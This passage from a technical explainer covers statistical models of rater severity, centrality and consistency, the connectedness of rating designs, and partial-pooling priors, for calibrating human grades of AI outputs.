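The only change is that each rater j now has their own thresholds, τ_jk, which sum to zero. With four thresholds, three are free, so each rater again has four free parameters, including severity. Psychometricians call this a partial credit form, after a model that gives each exam question its own thresholds. CRAN's *Estimation and Diagnostics for Many-Facet Measurement Models* (2026) documents an R package that fits both this form and the shared-threshold form.

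An analyst can also split each of a rater's thresholds into the shared threshold and a personal deviation from it. This deviation, called local severity, measures how strict the rater is at one step of the scale. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* (2026) proposes a many-facet Rasch model that includes these deviations as interactions between raters and thresholds. It reports that differences in local severity affected pass–fail decisions, and that leaving them out biased the estimates of both overall severity and the thresholds. The model recovered the true severities in simulations and fitted real essay ratings better than the standard model did.

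Local severity matters most when a decision depends on one step. Suppose a developer counts a response as acceptable if it gets a 4 or a 5. In the cumulative probit model, rater P accepts a response of quality 1 in 69% of cases. Another rater has cutpoints of −1.7, −0.7, 1.1 and 1.3, which also average zero. This rater's expected grade for the same response is 3.79, only 0.13 below P's, but the acceptance rate is 46%. Two raters can therefore have similar mean grades and still disagree about which responses are acceptable.

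### How centrality appears in the thresholds

In the Rasch model, the distance between a rater's thresholds measures that rater's preference for particular grades. The log-odds of a 3 against a 2 are θ − δ − α_j − τ_j3, and those of a 4 against a 3 are θ − δ − α_j − τ_j4. Subtracting the second from the first gives

τ_j4 − τ_j3 = log[P_3² / (P_2 × P_4)]

Because quality, difficulty and severity cancel out, the gap between a rater's thresholds on either side of a 3 measures how strongly the rater prefers a 3 to a 2 or a 4.

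The same subtraction for the outermost thresholds gives

τ_j5 − τ_j2 = log[(P_2 × P_4) / (P_1 × P_5)]

A central rater prefers a 2 to a 1 and a 4 to a 5, so the outermost thresholds are far apart. The outermost thresholds of a rater with extremity are close together or even reversed. The ratio in the brackets is about 20 with the thresholds from the earlier examples, which run from −1.5 to 1.5. It rises to about 148 if the outermost thresholds move to −2.5 and 2.5.

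The inner thresholds show which grades a central rater prefers. Uto and Ueno compare a rater whose thresholds are −1.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5 with one whose thresholds are −2, −1, 1 and 1.5. The thresholds on either side of a 3 are 0.5 apart for the first rater and 2 apart for the second. When a response's quality equals the rater's severity and there is no criterion term, the probability of a 3 is 34% for the first rater and 54% for the second.

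Spread has a similar effect in the cumulative probit model. If response quality follows a standard normal distribution, rater P gives a 1 or a 5 to 29% of responses, while rater Q gives one to only 8%.

### Central raters and inconsistent raters

A rater's mean grades can also look central because the rater makes large random errors. Rater R has the same cutpoints as P but makes random errors twice as large. R's expected grade is 4.23 at quality 2 and 1.77 at quality −2, and it differs from Q's by less than 0.1 at every quality from −3 to 3.

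Q and R differ in how their grades vary. For a response of quality 2, Q gives a 4 in 62% of cases and a 5 in 31%, and almost never gives less than a 3. R gives a 5 in 60% of cases, but a 1 or a 2 in 11%. R's grades are therefore much less informative about a response, and a model that includes only cutpoints would fit them badly.

Uto and Ueno add a discrimination parameter for each rater, which they call consistency. Their generalised model is

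log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = a_j × a_i × (θ − δ_i − α_j − τ_jk)

Here a_j is the rater's consistency and a_i is the discrimination of the task or criterion. A rater with a high a_j gives similar responses similar grades. On a five-point scale, each rater now has five numbers: consistency, severity and three free thresholds.

Grades from more consistent raters also count for more. Each step up the scale adds a_j × a_i × θ to the exponent instead of θ, so the estimate of a response's quality depends on a weighted total of its grades.

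Uto and Ueno tested the model by having 34 university students write essays on four topics and grade one another's work from 1 to 5. The students' consistency as graders ranged from 0.46 to 1.76, so a one-grade difference between essays counted nearly four times as much when it came from the most consistent student as when it came from the least consistent.

They also asked ten other students to grade the essays in unusual ways. They told one rater to give 2s and 4s to more than half of the essays. This rater's estimated thresholds left gaps of 1.69 around a 2 and 3.63 around a 4, but the two thresholds around a 3 were reversed, with a gap of −0.57. For a rater told to favour 1s and 5s, all four thresholds were in reverse order. Disordered thresholds may be a warning about the scale when all raters share them, but for a single rater they may only reflect a tendency to give extreme grades.

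The consistency parameter was harder to interpret. Uto and Ueno told three raters to spend no more than 15 seconds reading each essay, expecting inconsistent grades, but their consistency was 1.16 to 1.34, higher than that of most of the original students. The rater who favoured 1s and 5s had a consistency of only 0.41, and one told only to grade strictly had 0.43. A low value may therefore reflect either carelessness or an unusual standard that the other parameters don't fully capture.

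The essays had no known true quality, so Uto and Ueno estimated the writers' abilities from different random selections of grades and checked how well the estimates agreed. With five grades per writer, the average correlation was 0.60 for mean grades, 0.62 for the model with severity and separate thresholds, and 0.65 for the generalised model. With ten grades, the correlations were 0.72, 0.76 and 0.77. These gains are modest, and they may be somewhat overstated because the rater parameters came from the full set of grades.

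The extra parameters are also harder to estimate from small samples. In simulations with 30 people, three tasks and five raters, the typical error was 0.09 for a rater's severity, 0.34 for a threshold and 0.39 for consistency. With 100 people and five tasks, the error hardly changed for severity, at 0.08, but fell to 0.18 for thresholds and 0.13 for consistency. The severity estimate draws on all of a rater's grades, whereas each threshold estimate depends mostly on the grades next to that threshold.

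In another simulation, Uto and Ueno generated grades from a severity-only model and then altered those of some raters. When 60% of the raters were both inconsistent and limited to a few grades, the error in estimated ability was 0.21 with the generalised model and 0.29 with a simpler model that left out consistency. When only 20% of raters favoured a few grades and none were inconsistent, the simpler model was slightly better, with an error of 0.125 compared with 0.129. They conclude that extra parameters improve the estimates only when they remove more error from misfit than they add through imprecision.

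### A test on ratings of democracy

The largest comparison of these options comes from political science. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project asks experts to grade aspects of democracy in countries around the world. In *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) studied one of its questions, how free a country's citizens were from political killings by the state. The 1,048 experts used a scale from 1 (systematic killings) to 5 (none).

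Most experts graded one main country for every year from 1900 to 2015. Some also graded a second country, or several countries in a single year. The data resemble an AI evaluation in which specialists mainly grade responses in their own field.

Marquardt and Pemstein fitted six cumulative probit models. In two of them, all experts shared the same thresholds. In another two, each expert had an intercept that shifted all the thresholds equally, and in the last two, each expert had their own thresholds. One model in each pair also had a reliability parameter for each expert, which serves the same purpose as consistency in Uto and Ueno's model. The priors partly pooled experts with the same main country.

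On the real grades, the six sets of estimates correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.99. Including reliability made the estimates more certain in difficult cases such as Russia, where one expert graded the Stalin era as the freest from political killings. But the real data couldn't show whether intercepts or thresholds worked better, because the right answers weren't known.

They therefore simulated grades, treating the standardised average grade for each country and year as the truth, keeping the real assignment of experts to countries and years, and generating new grades from experts with known habits. They ran the simulation three times for each of 21 combinations of habits. The table shows the mean squared error of three models, all of which include reliability, when experts varied greatly in reliability. Giving every country and year the same average value would produce an error of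 1.

| How the simulated experts used the scale | Average grade | Shared thresholds | Own intercept | Own thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same way | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Each threshold varied moderately | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Each threshold varied greatly | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Thresholds varied greatly, in one direction per expert | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
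| All thresholds shifted equally, by a moderate amount | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| All thresholds shifted equally, by a large amount | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Personal thresholds did better than personal intercepts when experts differed moderately, even if each expert's true thresholds were all shifted by the same amount. Personal intercepts did better when experts differed greatly and each was harsh or lenient across the whole scale. Personal thresholds still did better when the thresholds varied greatly but independently of one another.

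For large equal shifts, the threshold model was also overconfident. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the intercept model.

The priors probably explain these results better than the usual account, which is that a flexible model fits better but needs more data. That account can't be the whole explanation, because the intercept model has fewer parameters and still did worse when all experts used the scale in the same way. Marquardt and Pemstein gave intercepts a prior standard deviation of 0.5 around the average for the expert's main country, and gave those country averages a standard deviation of 0.5 too. For thresholds, both values were 0.25, and each threshold varied independently.

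Together, these priors give an expert's intercept a standard deviation of 0.71. The average of an expert's four thresholds has a standard deviation of only 0.18, because independent deviations partly cancel out. Typical overall shifts are therefore about four times as large under the intercept model's priors. This helped in the simulation with large shifts, which had a standard deviation of 1.41. When there were no shifts, the wider priors allowed the model to fit real differences between countries as differences between their experts.

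A model could avoid this choice by giving each rater an overall shift with a wide prior and a separate deviation at each threshold with a narrow prior. It would then represent a uniformly harsh rater with one large shift instead of four large, similar deviations. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* divides severity into overall and local parts in the same way.

Marquardt and Pemstein consider the large equal shifts unlikely in practice. The shared thresholds ran only from −0.88 to 0.83, so about half of the simulated experts had shifts that reached beyond the outermost threshold. In the German essay exam, raters' severities spanned only about a third of the range of writers' abilities, so trained raters of AI responses probably fall closer to the moderate cases. But the model with personal thresholds and reliability doesn't always help when raters differ little. When all experts were equally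 reliable and used the scale in the same way, its error was 0.24, compared with 0.18 for the average grade.

The journal version, *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018), counts 1,171 experts and recommends a model with both personal thresholds and reliability as the default. It adds a shift-and-stretch model, which did worse than the recommended model in almost all the simulations, possibly because it didn't pool information across experts. A follow-up, *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021), found that shift-and-stretch models performed about as well as threshold models when both used pooling, while versions without it generally did poorly.

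The 2018 simulations also varied how much the experts' work overlapped. When experts graded every year for all their countries, the models did at least as well as simple averages, and much better when experts differed a lot. The models kept a substantial advantage even when each expert graded only one country, because experts on the same country could still be compared and the unreliable ones given less weight. But no grades connected one country's experts with another's, so the data alone could not be used to distinguish a peaceful country from one with lenient experts.

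## What the data must contain to tell harsh raters from weak responses

An AI evaluation in which different people grade different systems has the same problem that V-Dem has with experts who rate only one country. A more flexible model doesn't solve it, because in both Rasch and cutpoint models a grade depends only on the difference between a response's quality and the rater's standards.

### The missing zero and the missing unit

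Adding 1 to every quality and every cutpoint in the cumulative probit model changes no probability, just as adding 1 to every quality and every severity changes none in the Rasch model. The likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed grades, therefore stays the same, so the grades contain no information about where zero lies on the latent scale.

If raters can also differ in the size of their random errors, the grades don't determine the unit of the scale either. When rater j's error has a standard deviation of s_j, the probability becomes

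P(grade above k) = Φ((quality − c_jk) / s_j)

Doubling every quality, every cutpoint and every s_j leaves the probability of each rating unchanged. The standard Rasch model avoids this second ambiguity by giving all raters the same discrimination. Uto and Ueno's generalised model still has it, because doubling all the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds while halving every rater's consistency gives the same probabilities.

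The analyst has to add constraints, and some of them assume more than others.

| Constraint | What it fixes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity is 0 | Zero | Nothing about differences between raters, but 0 only means the average of this pool |
| Responses have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | Zero and unit | Nothing about differences within the evaluation, but a later set of better responses would also average 0 |
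| Two cutpoints of one rater have fixed values | Zero and unit | Nothing about the other raters, whose standards are relative to that rater's |
| Every rater's random error has a standard deviation of 1 | Unit | All raters are equally consistent |
| All raters have the same fixed cutpoints | Zero and unit | No rater is harsher or more central than another |

If the grades link all the raters, the first three constraints only set the scale's zero and unit. The last two restrict how raters can differ, so they can be wrong. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013) used the last one in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*. They combined 40,000 relevance grades that 51 people had given to search results, and fixed everyone's cutpoints at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 because personal cutpoints would leave the latent qualities unidentified. Their raters can differ in reliability but not in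 severity, so the model treats a harsh rater's low grades as evidence of low relevance. With enough overlap between raters, fixing two of one rater's cutpoints would have been sufficient.

None of these constraints reveals a bias that all raters share. A uniformly harsh pool lowers every quality estimate equally, so comparisons between systems remain valid, but a claim that a system's typical answer deserves a 4 does not. A shared preference for certain responses distorts the comparisons too. If all the raters reward length, the system that writes longer answers gets a higher quality estimate, and adding raters from the same pool doesn't help. (If only some raters reward length, their severity varies with the system, which is a different problem.) Detecting a shared bias requires outside information, such as the benchmark ratings that Eckes suggests.

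### A comparison with no answer

Suppose raters 1 and 2 grade only system A, raters 3 and 4 grade only system B, and each system's responses are all of equal quality. The grades show that rater 1 is 0.4 logits harsher than rater 2, and that rater 3 is 0.6 logits harsher than rater 4. Here are three sets of estimates for a Rasch model with shared thresholds.

| Severity of rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Quality of A | Quality of B | A minus B |
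|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −0.55 | −0.95 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1.00 |

In every row, quality minus severity is 0.8 for rater 1, 1.2 for rater 2, 0.2 for rater 3 and 0.8 for rater 4. The three rows therefore predict the same grades, although A is better than B in the first, equal to it in the second and worse in the third. All three also satisfy the usual constraint that mean severity is 0, so the constraint can't distinguish them. Any other gap between A and B would fit the grades equally well, because adding a constant to the quality of B and the severities of its raters changes no probability. More grades from the same design would make the comparison within each pair of raters more precise but would provide no information about the gap between the systems.

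Software may still report estimates when the data are disconnected. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, Facets, Linacre's program for many-facet Rasch analysis, then reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. Disconnection doesn't affect the standard errors or fit statistics, so the analyst can't detect it from them. Facets does run a separate check and labels each estimate with its subset. In one example, two students in the same subset have abilities of 0.09 and −2.25 logits, and the difference of 2.34 logits is meaningful. A student in another subset has an ability of −0.45, but the student at 0.09 may not be 0.54 logits better.

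The problem is easy to miss when only part of the design is disconnected. In *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997), two judges share half the people they rate and use the same three items, so the judges and items are linked. But half the people perform Task X and the other half Task Y. The Task X group scores lower, and the data can't show whether those people are less able or the task is harder. The same ambiguity would arise if system A answered one set of prompts and system B another, even if every rater graded both systems.

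If the only facets are raters and responses, you can check whether the raters are connected by starting with one rater, adding every response that rater graded, then adding everyone else who graded any of those responses, and repeating until nothing new appears. Any raters left over belong to a separate subset. With a third facet, sharing one element isn't enough. The procedure in Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* merges two lists of grades only if they share elements of two facets. For instance, raters 1 and 10 both rated person 3's essay B, so those ratings share a person and an essay and differ only in the rater.

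Winsteps guidance recommends analysing made-up grades before grading starts to check whether the plan is connected, then repeating the check as grades come in. At that stage, moving a few raters from one group to the other can still fix a disconnected plan.

### How a few shared responses close the gap

Now suppose that raters 2 and 3 both grade some additional responses. Comparing their grades on these responses shows how much harsher rater 3 is than rater 2. The three rows of the table imply severity differences of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 logits, respectively. If the shared grades indicate a difference of 1.0, the second row is right and the systems are equally good. The gap between A and B is 1.0 minus the severity difference, so any error in that difference produces an equally large error in the gap.

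If two raters grade the same m responses, the standard error of their estimated difference in severity is about √(2 / (m × V)), where V is the variance of a rater's grade for one of those responses. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval for that difference. It uses the thresholds from the earlier examples and two raters of roughly average severity, and assumes that everything else is known exactly.

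| Shared responses | Responses of quality 1 | Responses of quality 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.00 | ±1.97 |
| 20 | ±0.71 | ±1.39 |
| 50 | ±0.45 | ±0.88 |
| 100 | ±0.32 | ±0.62 |

With ten shared responses of quality 1, if the estimated gap is 0.5, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, even if the four raters have graded thousands of other responses. Reducing the margin of error from ±1 to ±0.5 would take about 40 shared responses of quality 1, or about 155 of quality 3.

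Excellent responses are little help in comparing raters' severity because nearly everyone gives them a 5. When two raters both give a response a 5, it provides no information about how their severity differs, since any difference could produce those scores. Winsteps therefore counts two elements as connected only through ratings that aren't at the extremes. In evaluations of strong systems, a design can seem well linked because raters share many responses, even though most of those responses provide little information about severity.

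Correcting for severity can be worse than not correcting when raters share too few responses. Suppose severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and one rater grades system A while another grades system B. Ignoring severity leaves an error in the estimated gap between the systems with a variance of 2 × 0.5², or 0.5. Correcting for it leaves an error with a variance of 2 / (m × V), where m is the number of responses both raters grade and V is the information each rating gives about severity. Correcting therefore helps only if the raters share at least 6 responses of quality 1, or at least 21 of quality 3.

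Each rater's threshold between two adjacent grades is estimated mostly from the responses given those grades, so the shared responses have to cover the part of the scale the analyst wants to correct. If raters can also differ in random error, the scales of two unlinked groups can have different units as well as different zeros, and linking them takes at least two shared responses of different quality.

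### When an assumption provides the link

A Bayesian model can produce an estimate for the disconnected design even without shared responses. Suppose its prior draws all four raters' severities from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The difference between the two groups' mean severities then has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model estimates the gap between A and B at 0.5, as in the first row of the table, with an interval from about −0.5 to 1.5.

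The interval is about as wide as the one from ten shared responses of quality 1, but here the prior links the systems. The grades contain no information about the difference between the two groups' mean severities, so collecting more grades would not narrow the interval much. The model would also give the same answer if the evaluator had assigned experienced doctors to system A and crowdworkers to system B, even though there would then be no reason to expect the two groups to be equally severe on average.

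The assumption is defensible if the evaluator draws the raters for each system at random from one pool. The two groups then differ in average severity only by chance, and the prior describes that chance difference. Adding raters then narrows the interval. With 20 per system instead of two, the margin falls from about ±1 to ±0.31. Randomly assigning responses to raters works similarly. If each rater gets a random sample from the same set, the samples have similar average quality, so the raters' mean grades are comparable even when no two raters share a response.

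Rasch analysts use a simpler version called group-anchoring. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* considers an exam with seven prompts in which each candidate answers only one. If the prompts were assigned at random, the analyst can force the seven groups of candidates to have the same mean ability and attribute the remaining differences between groups to prompt difficulty. Alternatively, the analyst can treat all the prompts as equally difficult and attribute the differences to ability. Linacre advises trying both. For raters, group-anchoring would mean forcing the groups to have exactly the same mean severity. This ignores chance differences in severity between random groups, which are large when each group has only two raters.

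Neither assumption is safe if candidates chose their own prompts, because weaker candidates may prefer easier ones. Winsteps suggests instead analysing each prompt separately and selecting consistently rated essays about half a logit apart. Experts then line up the sets by matching essays that show the same ability. Someone evaluating an AI could try this when doctors have graded the medical answers and lawyers the legal ones, although it replaces a statistical assumption with the experts' judgment of which answers are equally good.

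### Comparing rating designs

A fully crossed design, in which every rater grades every response, requires many ratings. In Linacre's example, 12 judges rated three exam essays from each of 32 students, for a total of 1,152 ratings. A rotating plan, in which the judges overlap on only some of the essays, still links all the judges and essays with 180 ratings. A minimal plan needs only 96, one for each essay.

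The minimal plan works because three different judges rate each student's three essays, and the model gives the student a single ability level for all three. The equivalent in AI evaluation is to give each system a single quality level for all its responses, while allowing for differences in prompt difficulty. If each response has its own quality level instead, a response with only one rater doesn't link that rater to any other. This constraint affects the summarisation data, because many summaries had only one rater and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of their model that included the system as a facet.

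To compare designs for AI outputs, suppose 12 raters grade 240 responses of quality 1 on one criterion, and each response has its own quality. The last column gives the standard error of the difference in severity between two raters, calculated with the same approximation as before.

| Design | Grades | Responses that two raters share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 2,880 | 240 | 0.10 |
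| Pairs, rotating through all possible partners | 480 | 3 or 4 | 0.35 |
| Pairs in a ring, two fixed partners per rater | 480 | 20 with each partner, otherwise none | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| 22 anchor responses for everyone, one rater for the rest | 482 | 22 | 0.34 |

Rotating pairs and anchor responses measure severity almost equally well for the same number of grades. Rotating pairs give every response two grades, but anchors leave 218 of the 240 responses with only one, so the quality of each of those is less certain. Anchors are convenient when raters join at different times, because a new rater can grade the same set.

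In the ring, each rater shares 20 responses with each of two neighbours. Neighbours are well linked, but comparing raters on opposite sides depends on five other people, and each link adds error. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, nevertheless found slightly smaller standard errors when raters shared many examinees with two partners than when they shared one examinee with each of many partners. This may be because Rasch software often calculates each standard error as if the other parameters were known, which leaves out the error that builds up along a chain. In their study, when only some examinees had two or more raters, the best design had all raters score one common linking set, but giving every examinee two raters was better still.

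Another option is to keep separate groups and have a few bridging raters grade for both. This suits specialist work, where most raters are qualified in only one field. But the comparison between groups then depends entirely on the bridging raters. If one of them is harsher in one field than in the other, that difference biases the estimated gap between the groups, so it is safer to use several.

An evaluator who only wants to compare systems can often avoid the problem by following Riley and colleagues' advice to have the same rater grade all the systems' outputs for an input. The raters then don't need to overlap. They do need to be linked if the evaluator wants to compare individual responses graded by different raters, or if no single rater can grade all the systems.

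### How much overlap is enough

Studies differ on how much linkage is needed partly because they use different standards for what it must achieve. Placing everyone on one scale takes very little linkage. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) had all the raters in a scoring session for a test of spoken English rate six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work. Every subset of the tapes tested was enough to establish minimal connectivity.

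The tapes with the highest scores, in the 50s and 60s, gave the most stable links, and the lowest-scoring tapes gave the least stable. Tapes on which the speaker's performance varied from item to item gave more stable links than tapes with a uniform performance, even though they were harder to rate. For the reasons above, the result for high-scoring tapes probably doesn't extend to AI responses that almost everyone gives the top grade.

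*Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* recommends a large linkage set with responses from the full score scale. It also reports that two human raters per response provide more connectedness than one human and an automated score. This suggests that a language model that grades every response would not fully replace a second person in linking the human raters. However, *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, a simulation of sparse designs, finds that estimates for examinees and tasks are quite robust to the size and make-up of the linking set.

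There must also be enough overlap to check the raters. In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, Wind and Jones (2019) were able to detect rater effects with all three types of incomplete design they compared, but the sensitivity of each indicator depended on the design, the type of effect and the share of raters who showed it.

Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* gives a rule of thumb of 30 observations for each element, such as a rater or a response, and at least 10 observations of each grade. A rater who grades eight responses on four criteria meets the first threshold. A single AI response almost never does, because eight raters would have to grade it on four criteria. Evaluators can therefore expect much more precise estimates for raters and systems than for individual responses. The second threshold can be hard to meet when few responses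 deserve a 1 or a 2.

These rules count all observations, but the estimated gap between two groups depends only on the grades that connect them. A rater's severity relative to the other group may therefore be poorly known even if the rater has given 300 grades.

### Vignettes and calibration questions

Surveys of well-being are an extreme case of the disconnected design, because each person rates only their own life. If one person reports a happiness of 70 and another reports 80, the second may be happier or may just use higher numbers. With anchoring vignettes, which King and colleagues proposed in 2004, respondents also rate the well-being of people in the same short fictional descriptions. Researchers use differences between these ratings to put everyone's answers on a common scale.

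The method assumes that respondents use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and that they all understand a vignette as describing the same level of well-being. The economist Angus Deaton objected to the second assumption, arguing that people whose lives are very different from the one described may be unable to imagine it fully. Others may fill in missing details from their own circumstances.

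Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to avoid this objection with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some were vignettes, and others were purely visual, such as how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, or how large a region is on a map of a fictional continent. The survey had nine questions of each type, in groups of three with low, medium and high levels. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer these and 33 questions about their well-being. Of 5,970 people who completed the survey on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 3,358 passed the quality checks.

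The model gives each respondent a shift and a stretch:

answer = shift + stretch × common-scale value + error

The common-scale value of a calibration question is the average of everyone's answers to it. This makes the average shift 0 and the average stretch 1, so the analyst again can't detect a habit shared by all respondents. To estimate one person's shift and stretch, the analyst plots that person's 18 answers against the averages and fits a straight line. This requires at least two calibration questions, for the same reason that two groups with different units need two shared responses.

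Respondents differed considerably in how they used the scale. The shift, re-centred at about 60 on the scale, had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The stretch was between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people, so a difference that someone with a stretch of 1 reports as 20 points may be 8 points for another person and 32 for a third.

To test the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their own height on the 0-to-100 scale and to give it in feet and inches. Adjusting the ratings raised the standardised relationship between the two from 0.49 to 0.85, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. These gains overstate the benefit of correcting for scale use, because the adjustment also removes random error from the standard deviation used to standardise the ratings. The same method reduced the variance of the well-being answers by more than half, but about four-fifths of that reduction came from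 removing random error and only one-fifth from correcting for differences in scale use.

Correcting individual answers was impractical even with 18 calibration questions. The typical standard error was 4.1 points for a person's shift and 0.27 for the stretch, compared with standard deviations of 9.1 and 0.38 across people's estimates. Benjamin and colleagues therefore adjust averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample. Adjustment hardly changed how life satisfaction related to income, age and other characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. People differed less in scale use around 70, the average for life satisfaction, than around 55, the average for the question about not feeling anxious.

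How people used the scale was only partly stable. When 2,472 people answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89% of the variance in stretch (centrality) persisted, but only 55% of the variance in shift (severity). If people who rate AI outputs are similar, a severity estimate from an earlier project is a weak substitute for new anchor responses, while a centrality estimate may last longer. However, these respondents were crowdworkers with no rubric training, and trained raters may be more consistent over time. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, the reviewer Caspar Kaiser called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

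People who evaluate AI outputs have an easier task than well-being researchers because a rater can see the whole response. Any response with several raters therefore already serves as a calibration question, and Deaton's objection is much weaker. Anchors should still come from the task itself. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all topics, so asking raters about the darkness of circles would miss much of how they grade summaries. The method also still assumes that each rater uses the scale consistently. Raters who recognise an anchor as a test may grade it more carefully than the others, which is a good reason to mix unmarked anchors in with ordinary responses.

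## Priors that let raters inform one another

Even a well-linked rater may have given too few grades for an analyst to estimate four separate cutpoints well. Suppose a rater with cutpoints at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 grades 20 responses of quality 1. The table shows how precisely these grades determine each cutpoint in the cumulative probit model if the analyst knows the responses' quality.

| Cutpoint between | Expected number of grades below it | Standard error |
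|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.3 | 0.43 |
| 3 and 4 | 6.2 | 0.29 |
| 4 and 5 | 13.8 | 0.29 |

The first row is optimistic because in 88% of such samples the rater gives no 1s, which makes the best-fitting value for the lowest cutpoint minus infinity. In 25%, the rater gives no 1s or 2s, and the two lowest cutpoints both have this problem. By contrast, all 20 grades contribute to an estimate of overall severity, which has a standard error of only 0.24.

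If no other rater in the pool has a lowest cutpoint below −3, this rater's is unlikely to be at minus infinity. Partial pooling builds this reasoning into the model by estimating each rater's parameters from both that rater's grades and everyone else's.

### Partial pooling with a normal prior

The usual approach is to assume that the raters' severities come from a normal distribution, and to estimate its mean m and standard deviation t along with everything else. If a rater's own grades give a severity estimate with standard error s, the pooled estimate is

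w × own estimate + (1 − w) × m, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

Suppose severity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters, and one rater's own grades suggest a severity of 1. The estimate of that rater's severity depends on how many responses of quality 1 the rater has graded.

| Grades from the rater | Standard error from own grades | Pooled severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
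| 20 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

With only five grades from a rater, chance probably accounts for about half of an estimate as high as 1, so it makes sense to move the estimate halfway to the mean. Across many raters with five grades each, pooling reduces the typical error from 0.48 to 0.35. With 20 grades each, the error falls only from 0.24 to 0.22.

Pooling matters more for the cutpoints. If each cutpoint varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.25, the rater with 20 grades gets a weight of 0.42 on their own data for the cutpoint between 3 and 4, but only 0.06 for the one between 1 and 2. The estimate of their lowest cutpoint therefore comes almost entirely from the pool.

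The weights depend on t, which is hard to estimate from a small panel. Even if an analyst knew the raters' severities exactly and their sample standard deviation was 0.5, the 95% interval for the population standard deviation would run from 0.30 to 1.44 with five raters, from 0.37 to 0.79 with 15, and from 0.44 to 0.58 with 100. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* therefore recommends independent priors on each rater's parameters for panels of about five, but considers a population distribution feasible when there are many raters. The analyst usually has to choose the width of independent priors in advance, and a poor choice can make the estimates much worse, as the V-Dem simulations with large shifts showed.

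### Keeping the cutpoints in order

Cutpoints have to increase from the bottom of the scale to the top, but separate normal priors allow them to cross. An induced Dirichlet prior avoids this by describing grades instead of cutpoints. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Here, the shares are the proportions of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s that a rater would give to responses of some reference quality, such as 0. Each cutpoint follows from the shares:

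c_k = Φ⁻¹(share of grades at or below k)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Because every share is positive, the cumulative shares rise with each grade, and so do the cutpoints.

The prior works like a set of imaginary grades. Suppose the pool's raters typically give 7% 1s, 24% 2s, 38% 3s, 24% 4s and 7% 5s at the reference quality of 0, and the analyst makes the prior worth 20 grades. A new rater grades 20 responses of that quality and gives five 2s, ten 3s and five 4s. These grades alone would put the outer cutpoints at minus and plus infinity. Adding the imaginary grades changes the shares to 3%, 25%, 44%, 25% and 3%, which puts the cutpoints at −1.83, −0.59, 0.59 and 1.83. The pool's outer cutpoints are −1.5 and 1.5, so the estimates still show some centrality, but they no longer imply that this rater would never give a 5 to a response of that quality.

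Fitting the model involves more than adding up grades because real responses differ in quality, but the effect is similar. If the model also estimates the typical shares and the number of imaginary grades from all the raters, the Dirichlet prior partially pools the cutpoints. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution has a single peak unless there are very few imaginary grades, so it describes one typical rater and the variation around that rater.

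### When a few raters are much harsher

A prior with one central peak can distort the estimates if the pool contains distinct groups. Suppose 12 of 15 raters have a severity of 0 and three have a severity of 1.5. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6. If the severity estimated from each rater's own grades has a standard error of 0.5, a normal prior with this mean and standard deviation gives that estimate a weight of 0.59. On average, the estimated severity is then 1.01 for the harsh raters and 0.12 for the others, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 1.5 to 0.89. If the harsh raters mostly graded one system, much of the severity missing from their estimates would instead lower that system's estimated quality.

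If the prior puts 80% of raters at exactly 0 and 20% at exactly 1.5, a rater whose own estimate is 1.5 has a 96% chance of belonging to the harsh group, and that rater's pooled estimate is 1.44. Across all 15 raters, the typical error is 0.50 without pooling, 0.38 with the normal prior and 0.29 with the two-group prior.

The two-group prior makes some estimates worse. If a harsh rater's own grades happen to give a severity of 0.75, halfway between the groups, the estimate is 0.30 with the two-group prior and 0.57 with the normal prior. Both are far too low, but the two-group estimate is worse because most raters belong to the other group.

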